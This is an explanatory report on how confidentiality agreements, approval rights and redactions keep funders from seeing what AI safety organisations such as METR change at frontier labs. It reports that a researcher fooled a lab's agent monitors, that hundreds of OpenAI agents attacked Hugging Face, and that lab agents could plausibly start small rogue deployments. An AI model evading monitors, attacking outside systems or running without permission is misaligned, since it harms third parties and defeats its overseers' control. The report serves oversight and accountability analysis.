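# Confidentiality agreements that hide AI safety organizations' influence on frontier labs

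## What safety organizations do for labs and what their funders need to know

AI safety organizations that work with frontier labs usually accept limits on what they may say about that work. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Safety organizations are groups outside the labs, usually nonprofits, that work to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Some of the limits come from nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid a party to reveal defined information and sometimes even the existence of the relationship. The organizations' funders, who range from small donors to large foundations, often give because they expect the money to change what labs do. But the confidentiality that gives an organization access to a lab can prevent its funders from finding out whether it changed anything there.

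METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a useful case to follow because it publishes a good deal about its own terms. It is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as the evaluations project of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became independent at the end of 2023. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

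### Testing, reviewing and advising

One of METR's jobs is to test models that labs give it, often before release, and measure what they can do. In November 2025, METR (2025) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, half of the time, tasks that take a skilled person about 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessors on the two dangers it examined, the automation of AI research and models that copy themselves and run outside anyone's control. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

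A lab may instead run the experiments itself, write its own case that a model is safe enough, and ask outsiders to review it. Anthropic did this in February 2026 with a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the work people gave it. METR (2026) received the unredacted version along with other materials and published a review. Three months later METR (2026) assessed another Anthropic report, on the risks from automating AI research, and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model with too small a sample and questions too coarse to show much about overall risk.

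Advice is harder to trace. METR developed an early version of the idea that a lab should tighten its safeguards as its models reach measured levels of capability, and published it in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policies. On its *Careers* page, METR takes credit for having "helped propose" this type of policy, which most major developers have since adopted. That advice was public, but much other advice is given in comments on drafts or conversations with a lab's safety team, and leaves nothing a funder could look up.

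Labs have their own reasons for inviting outside assessors. In a post on external testing, OpenAI describes them as a protection against self-confirmation. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says assessors may have data or expertise that a lab lacks, especially in specialized or classified fields. It also says they supplement internal safety work rather than replace it.

### Who pays METR

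Labs do not pay METR for its risk assessments, and METR turns down donations from employees of frontier labs. Donations cover most of its costs. The donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy, private individuals, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models. METR also earns a small income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Its funding is large for the field. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August 2026.

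METR accepts access to models from labs, along with free tokens, the units developers use to measure and bill model use. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, counts this among the organization's conflicting incentives. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several labs continue to provide free access even when METR has no evaluation under way. METR could presumably use donations to buy tokens for public models. But donations can't buy access to unreleased models, so METR would still depend on labs for that access, the dependence that matters most.

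These rules help a funder judge whether METR has a motive to go easy on a lab, but not whether the lab listened to METR.

### Why funders look for influence

If a safety organization such as METR averted a disaster, the world would look much the same to outsiders as if no disaster had been coming. Funders therefore look for more immediate signs of impact, and a change in a lab's behavior is one of the few that anyone can hope to see.

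Funders often settle for evidence that an organization works with a lab. In 2023, Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, published a profile of METR that listed its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as a positive indicator of its cost-effectiveness. A partnership shows that the lab granted access, which matters if the organization's plan depends on it, but not that the lab did anything differently afterwards. Adoption of the organization's work is firmer evidence. When Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' giving, explained a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition, it could point out that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had adopted the coalition's format for evaluation results.

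Many donors have neither kind of evidence. Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, cites a survey by the Berlin think tank Future Matters of 22 major donors who "earn to give", meaning they choose well-paid work in order to donate more. Thirteen of them could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Of the six who worked at frontier labs, four could not tell either. The sample is tiny and the survey concerns governance work in general, but the lab employees' answers are striking because those donors are closer to the labs than almost any other funder.

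Funders want to know about a safety organization's influence, meaning any change in what a lab does that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the organization. Suppose a tester discovers that a model gives dangerous chemistry advice whenever the user writes in Welsh, and the lab repairs the fault before release. If the lab's own staff would never have tried Welsh, the repair is entirely due to the tester. If they had planned a Welsh test for the following Monday, the tester only made the repair happen a few days sooner. "The lab fixed a flaw we found" is true in both cases, so that statement alone doesn't show funders how much influence the tester had.

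Real cases are less clear-cut, even when they are well documented. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone could download. To find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, OpenAI trained the model further for harmful uses and asked METR and other outsiders to criticize the experiments. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. One urgent request concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in biology protocols. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. By OpenAI's count, it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR treats one urgent item, clear criteria for calling a model high-risk, as only partly addressed.

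Few funders get a public record this detailed. OpenAI's model card, the technical document that accompanies a release, listed the recommendations the company had adopted and rejected. The record still doesn't prove METR's influence, because METR was one of several reviewers. OpenAI had also told reviewers to stick to proposals it could carry out within 14 business days, which favors changes its staff might have made anyway, and the lists don't show which of the adopted recommendations OpenAI already had in mind.

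Before giving, funders can estimate how much a donation would change a project's chance of success. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) estimates how likely 18 AI safety projects were to reach a set outcome with and without a donor's money. For Transluce, which makes tools for evaluating models, the outcome was that two frontier labs or government safety institutes would document their use of its tools in official evaluations. The forecast was 21% with no donation and 31% with the full $1.96 million. These figures come from automated web research by FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, so their precision deserves little trust. More importantly, the outcome counts only if public records document it, so a lab that used Transluce's tools every day without disclosing it would be counted the same as a lab that never used them.

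### Three causes of silence

Hidden influence is real influence that a funder cannot see. It has three causes, and an organization that tells a donor "we can't discuss that" may mean any of them.

Contracts are the most obvious reason funders may not know what a safety organization does for a lab. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post before METR could publish it. OpenAI therefore had the final say on what METR could tell its funders in that post.

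Some information is dangerous to publish. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's own AI agents for serious misbehavior, and found several new vulnerabilities. Until Anthropic fixes such a vulnerability, a full description would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, so a responsible tester would keep quiet even without a contract. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also says that labs need not share everything about their models, because transparency sometimes comes at the expense of security.

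An organization may also be free to speak but stay quiet to keep a lab's trust. Lewars passes on a warning from Future Matters that claiming credit in public can destroy an organization's most important relationships. METR has acknowledged this pressure. In a note to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents inside four labs, it wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller judgment calls. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. That is a respectable reason, though an organization that did not need the labs' goodwill might have decided differently about what to leave out.

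A funder should care why an organization is silent, because the reason determines who can end the silence. If a contract forbids speech, only the lab can release the organization, but the funder can ask what the terms are, when they expire, and whether the organization tried to negotiate better ones. If the information is dangerous, nobody should release it, but the danger usually lies in the details. A statement like "Anthropic changed its monitoring after our test" gives an attacker very little. If the organization has chosen discretion, no contract or hazard prevents it from telling the funder more in private. It may be right not to, but discretion also suits an organization that has nothing to report.

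The causes overlap. An unrepaired vulnerability may be dangerous to describe and also fall under an NDA, and the tester may welcome both reasons not to publish. A funder could usefully ask what the organization would publish if the contract ended today.

### What each side gets from the terms

Labs have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential. Competitors could use details of an unreleased model's capabilities and release date, and attackers could use details of a lab's security. The methods behind a model are also trade secrets. An outside organization that holds any of this information becomes a target too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public models. Attackers, possibly the same ones, later probed its internet-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but such attacks give labs good reason to be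 strict about what they share.

METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, in a post on how it protects confidential information. Only the researchers on a given evaluation can see an unreleased model's output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows which lab built it. Staff may not use non-public information when commenting on a lab. METR also warns them against confirming that they lack access to something, since a listener can work out by elimination what they do have access to.

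The most important detail for a funder is that METR applies the six levels to lab relationships, policy work and funding as well as to models. The rules that keep a competitor from learning about an unreleased model can therefore also cover the relationships through which METR might influence a lab's decisions. Labs can be equally guarded about which outside organizations they use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers, while another company preferred not to name the organizations it used. A funder of one of those unnamed organizations could not confirm from the company's answer that the work took place.

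In return the organization gets evidence it could not obtain any other way. For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning before they answer, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside the labs plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. Tests of public models alone could hardly have supported that conclusion. METR told its donors in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that this depth of access had let it bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

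The same progress report is typical of what a well-informed donor sees. METR describes the access it won and its findings, including that its researcher at Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. It says little about what the labs changed as a result, though funders who give to influence labs need that information most.

An organization bound by a confidentiality agreement can still tell a funder privately that a lab changed course because of its work, but the funder can't check this without seeing evidence that could prove it false. Funders have to decide how much weight to give such claims when making grants. Some funders will know someone inside the lab who can vouch for the claim, but some organizations have many such contacts while others, perhaps just as effective, have none. Funders also have to consider whether secrecy steers money toward well-connected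 organizations.

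## What the agreements forbid, clause by clause

An organization's agreement with a lab determines whether it may claim influence, even privately, but labs rarely publish these agreements. The fullest public sample seems to be the appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which excerpts the company's agreements with the outside groups that assess its models before release. Nothing comparable from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta appears to be public, so for those labs funders have to rely on what organizations say about the terms they signed.

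OpenAI calls its excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one contract. Some place duties on a "Supplier" and others on a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party", and the two wordings allow different things. An organization that signed the supplier wording may therefore lack a permission that appears only in the researcher wording.

### The definition of confidential information

Under OpenAI's published supplier wording, confidential information includes anything the supplier learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research in the course of the work. It also includes the "Supplier Work Product", meaning what the organization itself produces for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement. The supplier must hold all of this in strict confidence and may not disclose it to others. The text makes no exemption for the supplier's donors.

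To claim influence, an organization has to say what it told the lab and what the lab then did. Suppose a tester warns OpenAI in a memo that a safeguard fails when a user spreads a dangerous request over several messages, and OpenAI strengthens the safeguard. The memo is work product and the fix is information about OpenAI's technology, so a grant report that mentioned either would breach the agreement unless OpenAI had consented or had already made the facts public. If OpenAI described the fix in the system card it published with the model, the tester could cite that passage, but would still need the memo to show that its warning led to the fix.

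The supplier wording exempts information that is already public through no fault of the supplier, that the supplier already held without restriction, or that it received from someone free to share it. An organization can therefore still share ideas it published before signing, and it can show a funder its dated proposal next to the lab's later policy. These exemptions don't cover advice the organization first worked out during the engagement.

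METR did its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude entirely under NDA. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that it had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the labs. The lack of responsibility should concern funders as much as the lack of a right. A financial auditor who finds something badly wrong has to report it, so investors can take some comfort from a clean report. METR had no such duty, so its donors could not infer from its silence that it had found nothing wrong.

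Because the terms are confidential, a funder who asks an organization what it signed may get no answer. OpenAI loosened this restriction when it published the excerpts, which its assessors can now presumably discuss, though it is less clear whether an assessor may confirm which wording it signed. The amount of any payment would normally be confidential too. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, and some decline it. An organization that accepted might be unable to tell a donor how much of its budget comes from OpenAI.

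### Approval, embargoes and end dates

Under the supplier wording, the organization may use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication. It must not reveal confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI must approve the use in writing before "any publication or disclosure". This approval right is stronger than a prepublication review in which the lab may comment but cannot stop publication. OpenAI says its checks are for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit refusals to those grounds.

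The word "disclosure" matters to funders. A report emailed to a single foundation is arguably a disclosure even though it isn't a publication, so OpenAI could claim a say over it. An organization that only had to let its lab review work before publication could send its donors anything that wasn't confidential, with a delay of a few weeks at most. Labs do not always insist on approval. METR's agreements for its 2026 pilot assessment of four labs gave none of them the right to approve the public report.

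OpenAI's excerpts impose an embargo without a fixed end date. Anything an organization discovers by using a "Non-Public Model" is confidential, and the excerpts define this as a model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the day the organization proposes to publish. Once OpenAI releases the model, this restriction ends, and the organization needs only OpenAI's approval to publish results about it.

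But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models, and testers often work on early snapshots. The team that became METR had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but never the final one. Under the wording OpenAI published in 2025, findings about a snapshot that never reached the public could stay confidential even after the finished model was on sale. The problem would be worse if testers found a flaw so serious that OpenAI abandoned the model. They would have had about as much influence as testers can have, but could not discuss it because the model would never be released.

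The researcher wording also ends confidentiality two years after each piece of information is disclosed, so an organization could repeat in March 2028 what a lab told it in March 2026. A donor who decides each year whether to renew a grant would usually have to decide before then. Trade secrets, however, stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, and a lab could plausibly claim that status for its training methods and the workings of its safeguards, which are among the things a safety organization most wants to change. The part of the supplier wording that OpenAI has published has no end date.

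The researcher wording also allows disclosures required by law or court order. The organization must still try to limit what it reveals, seek confidential treatment, and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. So a regulator with the power to demand an answer can get one. The exception doesn't cover a tester who volunteers a warning to a regulator, though other laws, such as whistleblower protections, might help. Funders can't compel disclosure, so the exception doesn't directly help them.

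### FrontierMath and the ban on naming a lab

OpenAI's excerpts require the terms of the relationship to be kept secret but don't expressly require the same of the relationship itself, and the company publicly names several of its assessors. Other arrangements conceal the lab's identity, at least for a time. The best-documented example comes from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that measures AI progress. Epoch is not strictly a safety organization, but it has the same kind of relationship with its funders as safety organizations do. According to its *Our Funding*, Epoch relies primarily on donors, including the large foundation Coefficient Giving.

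In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at its core. It owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch planned to withhold. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement. It received permission before OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20 and presented the model's FrontierMath score as a record.

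Epoch AI then updated its paper to thank OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. Readers could not tell from this that OpenAI owned the problems or could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI acknowledges that it explained ownership and access only in a later clarification, not when it announced the partnership.

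The more than 60 mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had signed NDAs of their own, which according to The Decoder covered only the problems. Those NDAs had a good reason, since a benchmark loses much of its value once a developer can train a model on its questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators, as well as labs, have information they need to protect, and that current methods of outside evaluation do particularly little to protect it. Some of an organization's secrecy may therefore protect its own tests and be unrelated to a lab's wishes. With FrontierMath, though, many of the mathematicians kept their problems secret without knowing that OpenAI was involved and had access to most of them.

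In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained publicly that contributors had not been told about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He also wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership.

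Epoch's clarification suggested a narrower restriction than the apology had. The agreement had not prevented Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch hadn't told them consistently. So the contract explains why contributors never learned OpenAI's name from Epoch, but not why many of them didn't know an AI company was involved. A funder who hears "our contract stopped us" should find out exactly what the contract prohibited, because people can honestly remember a restriction as broader than it was.

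Epoch has explained only what it could tell the mathematicians who contributed, but if the restriction applied to public statements, a donor who asked in November 2024 whether a lab had a stake in FrontierMath could probably have received a useful answer. Epoch could have said that an AI company had commissioned most of the problems and that it could not name the company. The donor would then have known to ask about ownership and access, which Epoch's paper and announcement gave no reason to do.

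A ban on naming a lab can hide the lab's funding of an organization, though discussions of confidentiality among safety organizations tend to assume that it hides good work. The FrontierMath agreement hid OpenAI's money and its rights over the product, which a donor would want to know about before relying on Epoch's independence. If the same clause had applied to a safety organization whose tests persuaded OpenAI to delay a model, that organization would also have had to keep quiet about OpenAI. A donor who heard "we do work with a lab that we can't name" could not have told whether the organization was influencing the lab, the lab was paying the organization, or both.

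The lab also decides when the secrecy ends. Epoch does not explain why OpenAI gave permission when it did, but by then OpenAI was about to use the benchmark in a product launch. A lab that had delayed a model because of embarrassing test results would have less reason to allow disclosure. If labs generally give permission when disclosure suits them, funders will hear more about collaborations that flatter labs than about those in which an organization made a lab do something it disliked.

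METR's 2026 pilot let each company withdraw silently before approving the release of any non-public information, so readers can't tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Epoch has promised to disclose sponsorship and data access proactively from now on, but this promise is useful to donors only if Epoch refuses contracts that would prevent such disclosure.

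### Non-disparagement clauses

An NDA protects information, so an organization bound by one can still criticize a lab on the basis of public facts. A non-disparagement clause forbids the criticism itself. No public document shows a frontier lab imposing such a clause on a safety organization, and OpenAI's published excerpts contain none, though the full agreements might. But OpenAI did impose non-disparagement clauses on departing employees, some of whom later worked at organizations that assess labs.

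The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, saw OpenAI's exit agreement. It barred former employees from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. A safety organization might therefore employ a former OpenAI employee who could not criticize the company or explain why.

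*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out who was still bound by the clause. It was named after the warrant canary, a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for data, which the company removes if it receives one. The post relied on former employees who were free to speak, because if two of them announced that OpenAI had released them, a third's silence would become more conspicuous. It initially counted at least 12 former employees working in AI policy and six in safety evaluations, some in leadership positions. It later dropped two people at METR from its examples, head of policy Chris Painter, who reported never having signed, and Beth Barnes, who reported that OpenAI had recently released her.

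Silence remained hard to interpret, however. One former employee wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI had lifted the duty not to criticize the company but apparently not the duty to keep the agreement secret, and that they had to ask permission to mention their release. Piper, who also commented, was confident that OpenAI had widely withdrawn the non-disparagement clause and was not surprised that most people had not announced their release.

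Barnes's comment gives the best idea of how much such a clause affects an organization. She had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she later received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. She did not recall the threat of financial penalties affecting her decisions. But she thought that having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted labs to see that she kept her agreements and could be trusted with confidential information. In her experience, people held back criticism more because of ordinary confidentiality agreements, labs' informal power to be less helpful to those who annoy them, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than advocates. If she is right, knowing that an organization has no non-disparagement clause tells a funder fairly little about how freely it can speak.

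The table below sets out what each clause can keep from a funder and how much of it is on the public record.

| Clause | What it can stop an organization telling a funder | Evidence that labs use it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of confidential information | What it advised, and what the lab did in response | Text published by OpenAI |
| Secrecy of the terms | Which clause silences it, and what the lab pays | Text published by OpenAI |
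| Ban on naming the lab | Which lab it works with, depends on or has influenced | Epoch AI describes the clause; the text is not public |
| Approval right | Any finding the lab has not cleared, possibly even in a private grant report | Text published by OpenAI; its reach into private reports is an inference |
| Prepublication review | Little, apart from confidential details, though it can cause delay | METR sent labs a courtesy draft in 2026, for notice rather than approval |
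| Embargo | Results from a model before its release, and perhaps permanently if the lab cancels it | Follows from the text published by OpenAI |
| Non-disparagement | An unfavorable opinion of the lab, even one based on public facts | Documented for OpenAI's former employees; only plausible for organizations |
| Duration | Anything learned in the past two years, and trade secrets for longer | Text published by OpenAI, in the researcher wording only |
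| Exception for law or court order | Nothing; it permits disclosure, but a funder cannot invoke it | Text published by OpenAI, in the researcher wording only |

### METR's rules for its own staff

An organization may give its staff stricter confidentiality rules than its agreements require. METR does this with the six-level policy it described in February 2026. The most restricted level covers the model, the timing of the evaluation and the developer's name, so staff say "playful-panda lab" rather than name the company.

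METR also keeps the details of its sensitive policy projects from the rest of its staff, so the person who meets donors may not know what a colleague has advised a lab to do. If a donor asks whether METR has influenced a certain lab's security plans, that person may honestly answer "not that I know of", which could tell the donor almost nothing.

In individual training, a colleague questions new staff as an outsider might, and the policy supplies standard responses to sensitive questions. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes revealing calendar titles on the screens outside meeting rooms, betting on public prediction markets about matters METR may have inside information about, and confirming that METR does not have access to something.

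Refusing to confirm a lack of access works only if staff do it every time. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that METR is testing an unreleased Google model, and asks. If METR's staff said "no" whenever that was true and "I can't comment" otherwise, the donor could conclude from "I can't comment" that METR was testing the model. If staff give that reply whether or not there is a test, the donor's estimate stays at 30%. The rule also has to hold over time, because a truthful "no" in May would make "I can't comment" in June strong evidence that testing had begun.

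The same reasoning applies to questions about influence. A donor might ask whether Google changed anything after METR reviewed its monitoring. If the review was confidential, "no, they ignored us" would reveal that it had taken place and that Google had rejected the advice. "Yes" would reveal just as much. METR's staff can protect the lab only by declining to answer in both cases, and also when there was no review. So an ineffective organization can't tell donors what they most need to hear from it, that it tried and the lab did nothing, even when its staff would be willing to.

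METR's rule that staff may comment on labs only from public information leaves a little more room. The policy discourages sweeping judgments, such as a claim that a lab is nowhere near some level of capability, except in official communication. But it explicitly lets staff point out that a lab's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. A donor can check such a statement against the lab's published policy, and it amounts to a partial "no" because METR wants a change that the policy doesn't include. The donor still can't learn how hard METR pressed for the change in private, or whether the lab has adopted it internally without publishing it.

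In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR told readers not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, because it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation and nobody had formally expected the results to inform the decision to release the models. This was useful to any donor who had assumed otherwise. METR could say it without disclosing anything secret because OpenAI had already described the GPT-4 testing in its system card. If a lab has never acknowledged the work, an organization can't publicly correct an exaggerated idea of its influence without revealing that the work took place.

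## How findings are delayed, redacted or approved before publication

When a lab lets an organization publish, funders see only the last of several versions. By then, the lab has decided what the organization could look at, received a private account of the findings, commented on a draft and removed whatever it considers confidential. Some agreements also let the lab refuse publication altogether. Outsiders rarely learn what happened between the first version and the last, but when OpenAI invited in a group of investigators in the summer of 2026, it agreed at the outset that they could describe the terms they worked under.

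### How an investigation at OpenAI reached the public

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study what the agents had done, and the three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how they reached them.

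Before the investigation began, OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the scope excluded the company's plans for preventing another attack. Donors can therefore learn from the report how the agents organized the attack, but not whether the outside investigation changed what OpenAI does.

The investigators then reported privately to OpenAI. In their first report, they raised questions about how the company had assembled its data, and OpenAI invited them back to clarify those questions. In their second, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, the records of what each agent did and thought. This exchange is the clearest sign in the finished report that OpenAI responded to outside criticism. If the agreement had kept the process secret, funders would have seen only a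 finished report that didn't show the investigators had obtained better data by asking for it.

OpenAI also reviewed the draft. It could remove any non-public information, but its comments went further, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. People who know a system well can catch real mistakes, and the investigators stand by their substantive claims. But without the earlier draft, a funder can't tell whether a sentence was softened because it was wrong or because OpenAI disliked it. The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

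The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they weren't sure what an agent had meant. The paraphrases are probably faithful, but readers can't check whether they would have interpreted the original passages differently.

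The report opens with a redaction statement, a published note on whether the material removed from a report affected its conclusions. According to the statement, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what is noted in the text. Wijk and colleagues also published the report on Redwood's website with the same statement. A donor who trusts the investigators can rule out that the missing passages supported a different verdict. The statement doesn't cover matters outside the report's scope, such as OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat.

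### OpenAI's right of approval

When METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it had no right to disclose what it found, so its findings could have stayed inside the labs permanently. By August 2025, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it could expect to publish a detailed report, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it first.

METR disclosed this in a note on its independence. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked about the redactions, METR staff member Lucas Sato replied that METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report it had sent OpenAI six days before publication, and details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist". Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

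The checklist is the most important of the three for a funder. It lists assumptions that METR can't test from outside and asks the lab to confirm, for example that the lab hasn't trained the model to hide an ability METR is trying to measure. METR wrote in a progress report for its supporters that OpenAI's answers had increased its confidence that its results weren't misleading. So donors knew that METR had relied on OpenAI's word, but they couldn't read OpenAI's exact answers, which matters because a firm "no" would deserve more trust than a "not as far as we know".

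OpenAI still had the right of approval in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) described in a footnote an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not judge METR's conclusions. METR changed neither its conclusions nor its tone, and it could freely publish anything based only on information that was public by then. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

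METR's experience with this understanding is only partly reassuring. OpenAI would be most tempted to use its legal right if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. METR instead found that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and fell short of the highest danger level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had little reason to block publication of those findings, so a funder can infer little from its restraint about how it would treat a worse result.

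### Anthropic's redactions and its veto

Anthropic has given METR a different job, reviewing risk reports that the company writes itself. Anthropic can therefore remove information from both its own report and METR's review.

The first of these reviews concerned a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave a small METR team the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team examined:

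- how much Anthropic had removed;
- whether its published reasons were good ones;
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR approved of the redactions overall. Anthropic had removed technical details about its training methods, the state of its research and the differences between its models, and METR agreed that competitors could plausibly have used those details.

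Some of the missing material mattered to METR's conclusions, even though METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold it. Anthropic withheld an estimate of how much more computing power had effectively gone into training Claude Opus 4 than into an earlier model, as well as details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize both. The published report then mentioned that Anthropic had shared such an estimate, but did not give the estimate itself.

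METR also published all the assumptions on its assurance checklist, but not Anthropic's answers. To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that set out to game the review.

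Confidentiality can keep evaluators from checking each other's work. Apollo Research had also tested an early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic gave METR permission to talk with Apollo about what it had observed. A funder who hopes one evaluator can confirm another's account should ask whether the lab lets the two talk to each other.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) supported all five, since publishing the text would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. But METR found that one passage Anthropic had removed to protect intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm to itself. These objections are small, but they show that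 METR was free to disagree publicly with Anthropic's redactions.

A report can leave out evidence without redacting it. METR's comments covered only what Anthropic had written into its report and then removed. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not consider whether any of those answers belonged in the report. The gap was wider in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from automating research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions in that report, yet METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see in full.

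Anthropic could also review METR's text, and it asked for no changes to the 2025 review. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor criticism that revealed too much about how Anthropic's training had changed between two models, and in May it removed nothing. But for both 2026 reviews, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR says this was because the arrangement was still a pilot, and it wants future agreements to limit labs to redactions.

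The May review tested the veto because it was unfavorable to Anthropic, which let METR publish two criticisms. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR also found an error in how Anthropic reported a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had said that none of them thought the model had reached a certain danger threshold, but one had never directly answered the question.

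METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, months after release, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. So Anthropic had to accept public criticism of its argument, but not a public finding that its model was dangerous, and nobody outside the company can know whether it would have vetoed such a finding.

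Anthropic also agreed that METR could say publicly, during each review, that the review was taking place. This made the veto harder to use quietly, because people would probably have asked about an announced review that was never published.

Publication review caused little delay. METR sent Anthropic its March review on March 4 and published it on March 12. For the May review, this took from April 27 to May 8. Questions and drafts took up most of the preceding weeks. Funders who make decisions once a year would notice a review that never appeared but would hardly notice delays this short.

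### Silent exit from the Frontier Risk Report

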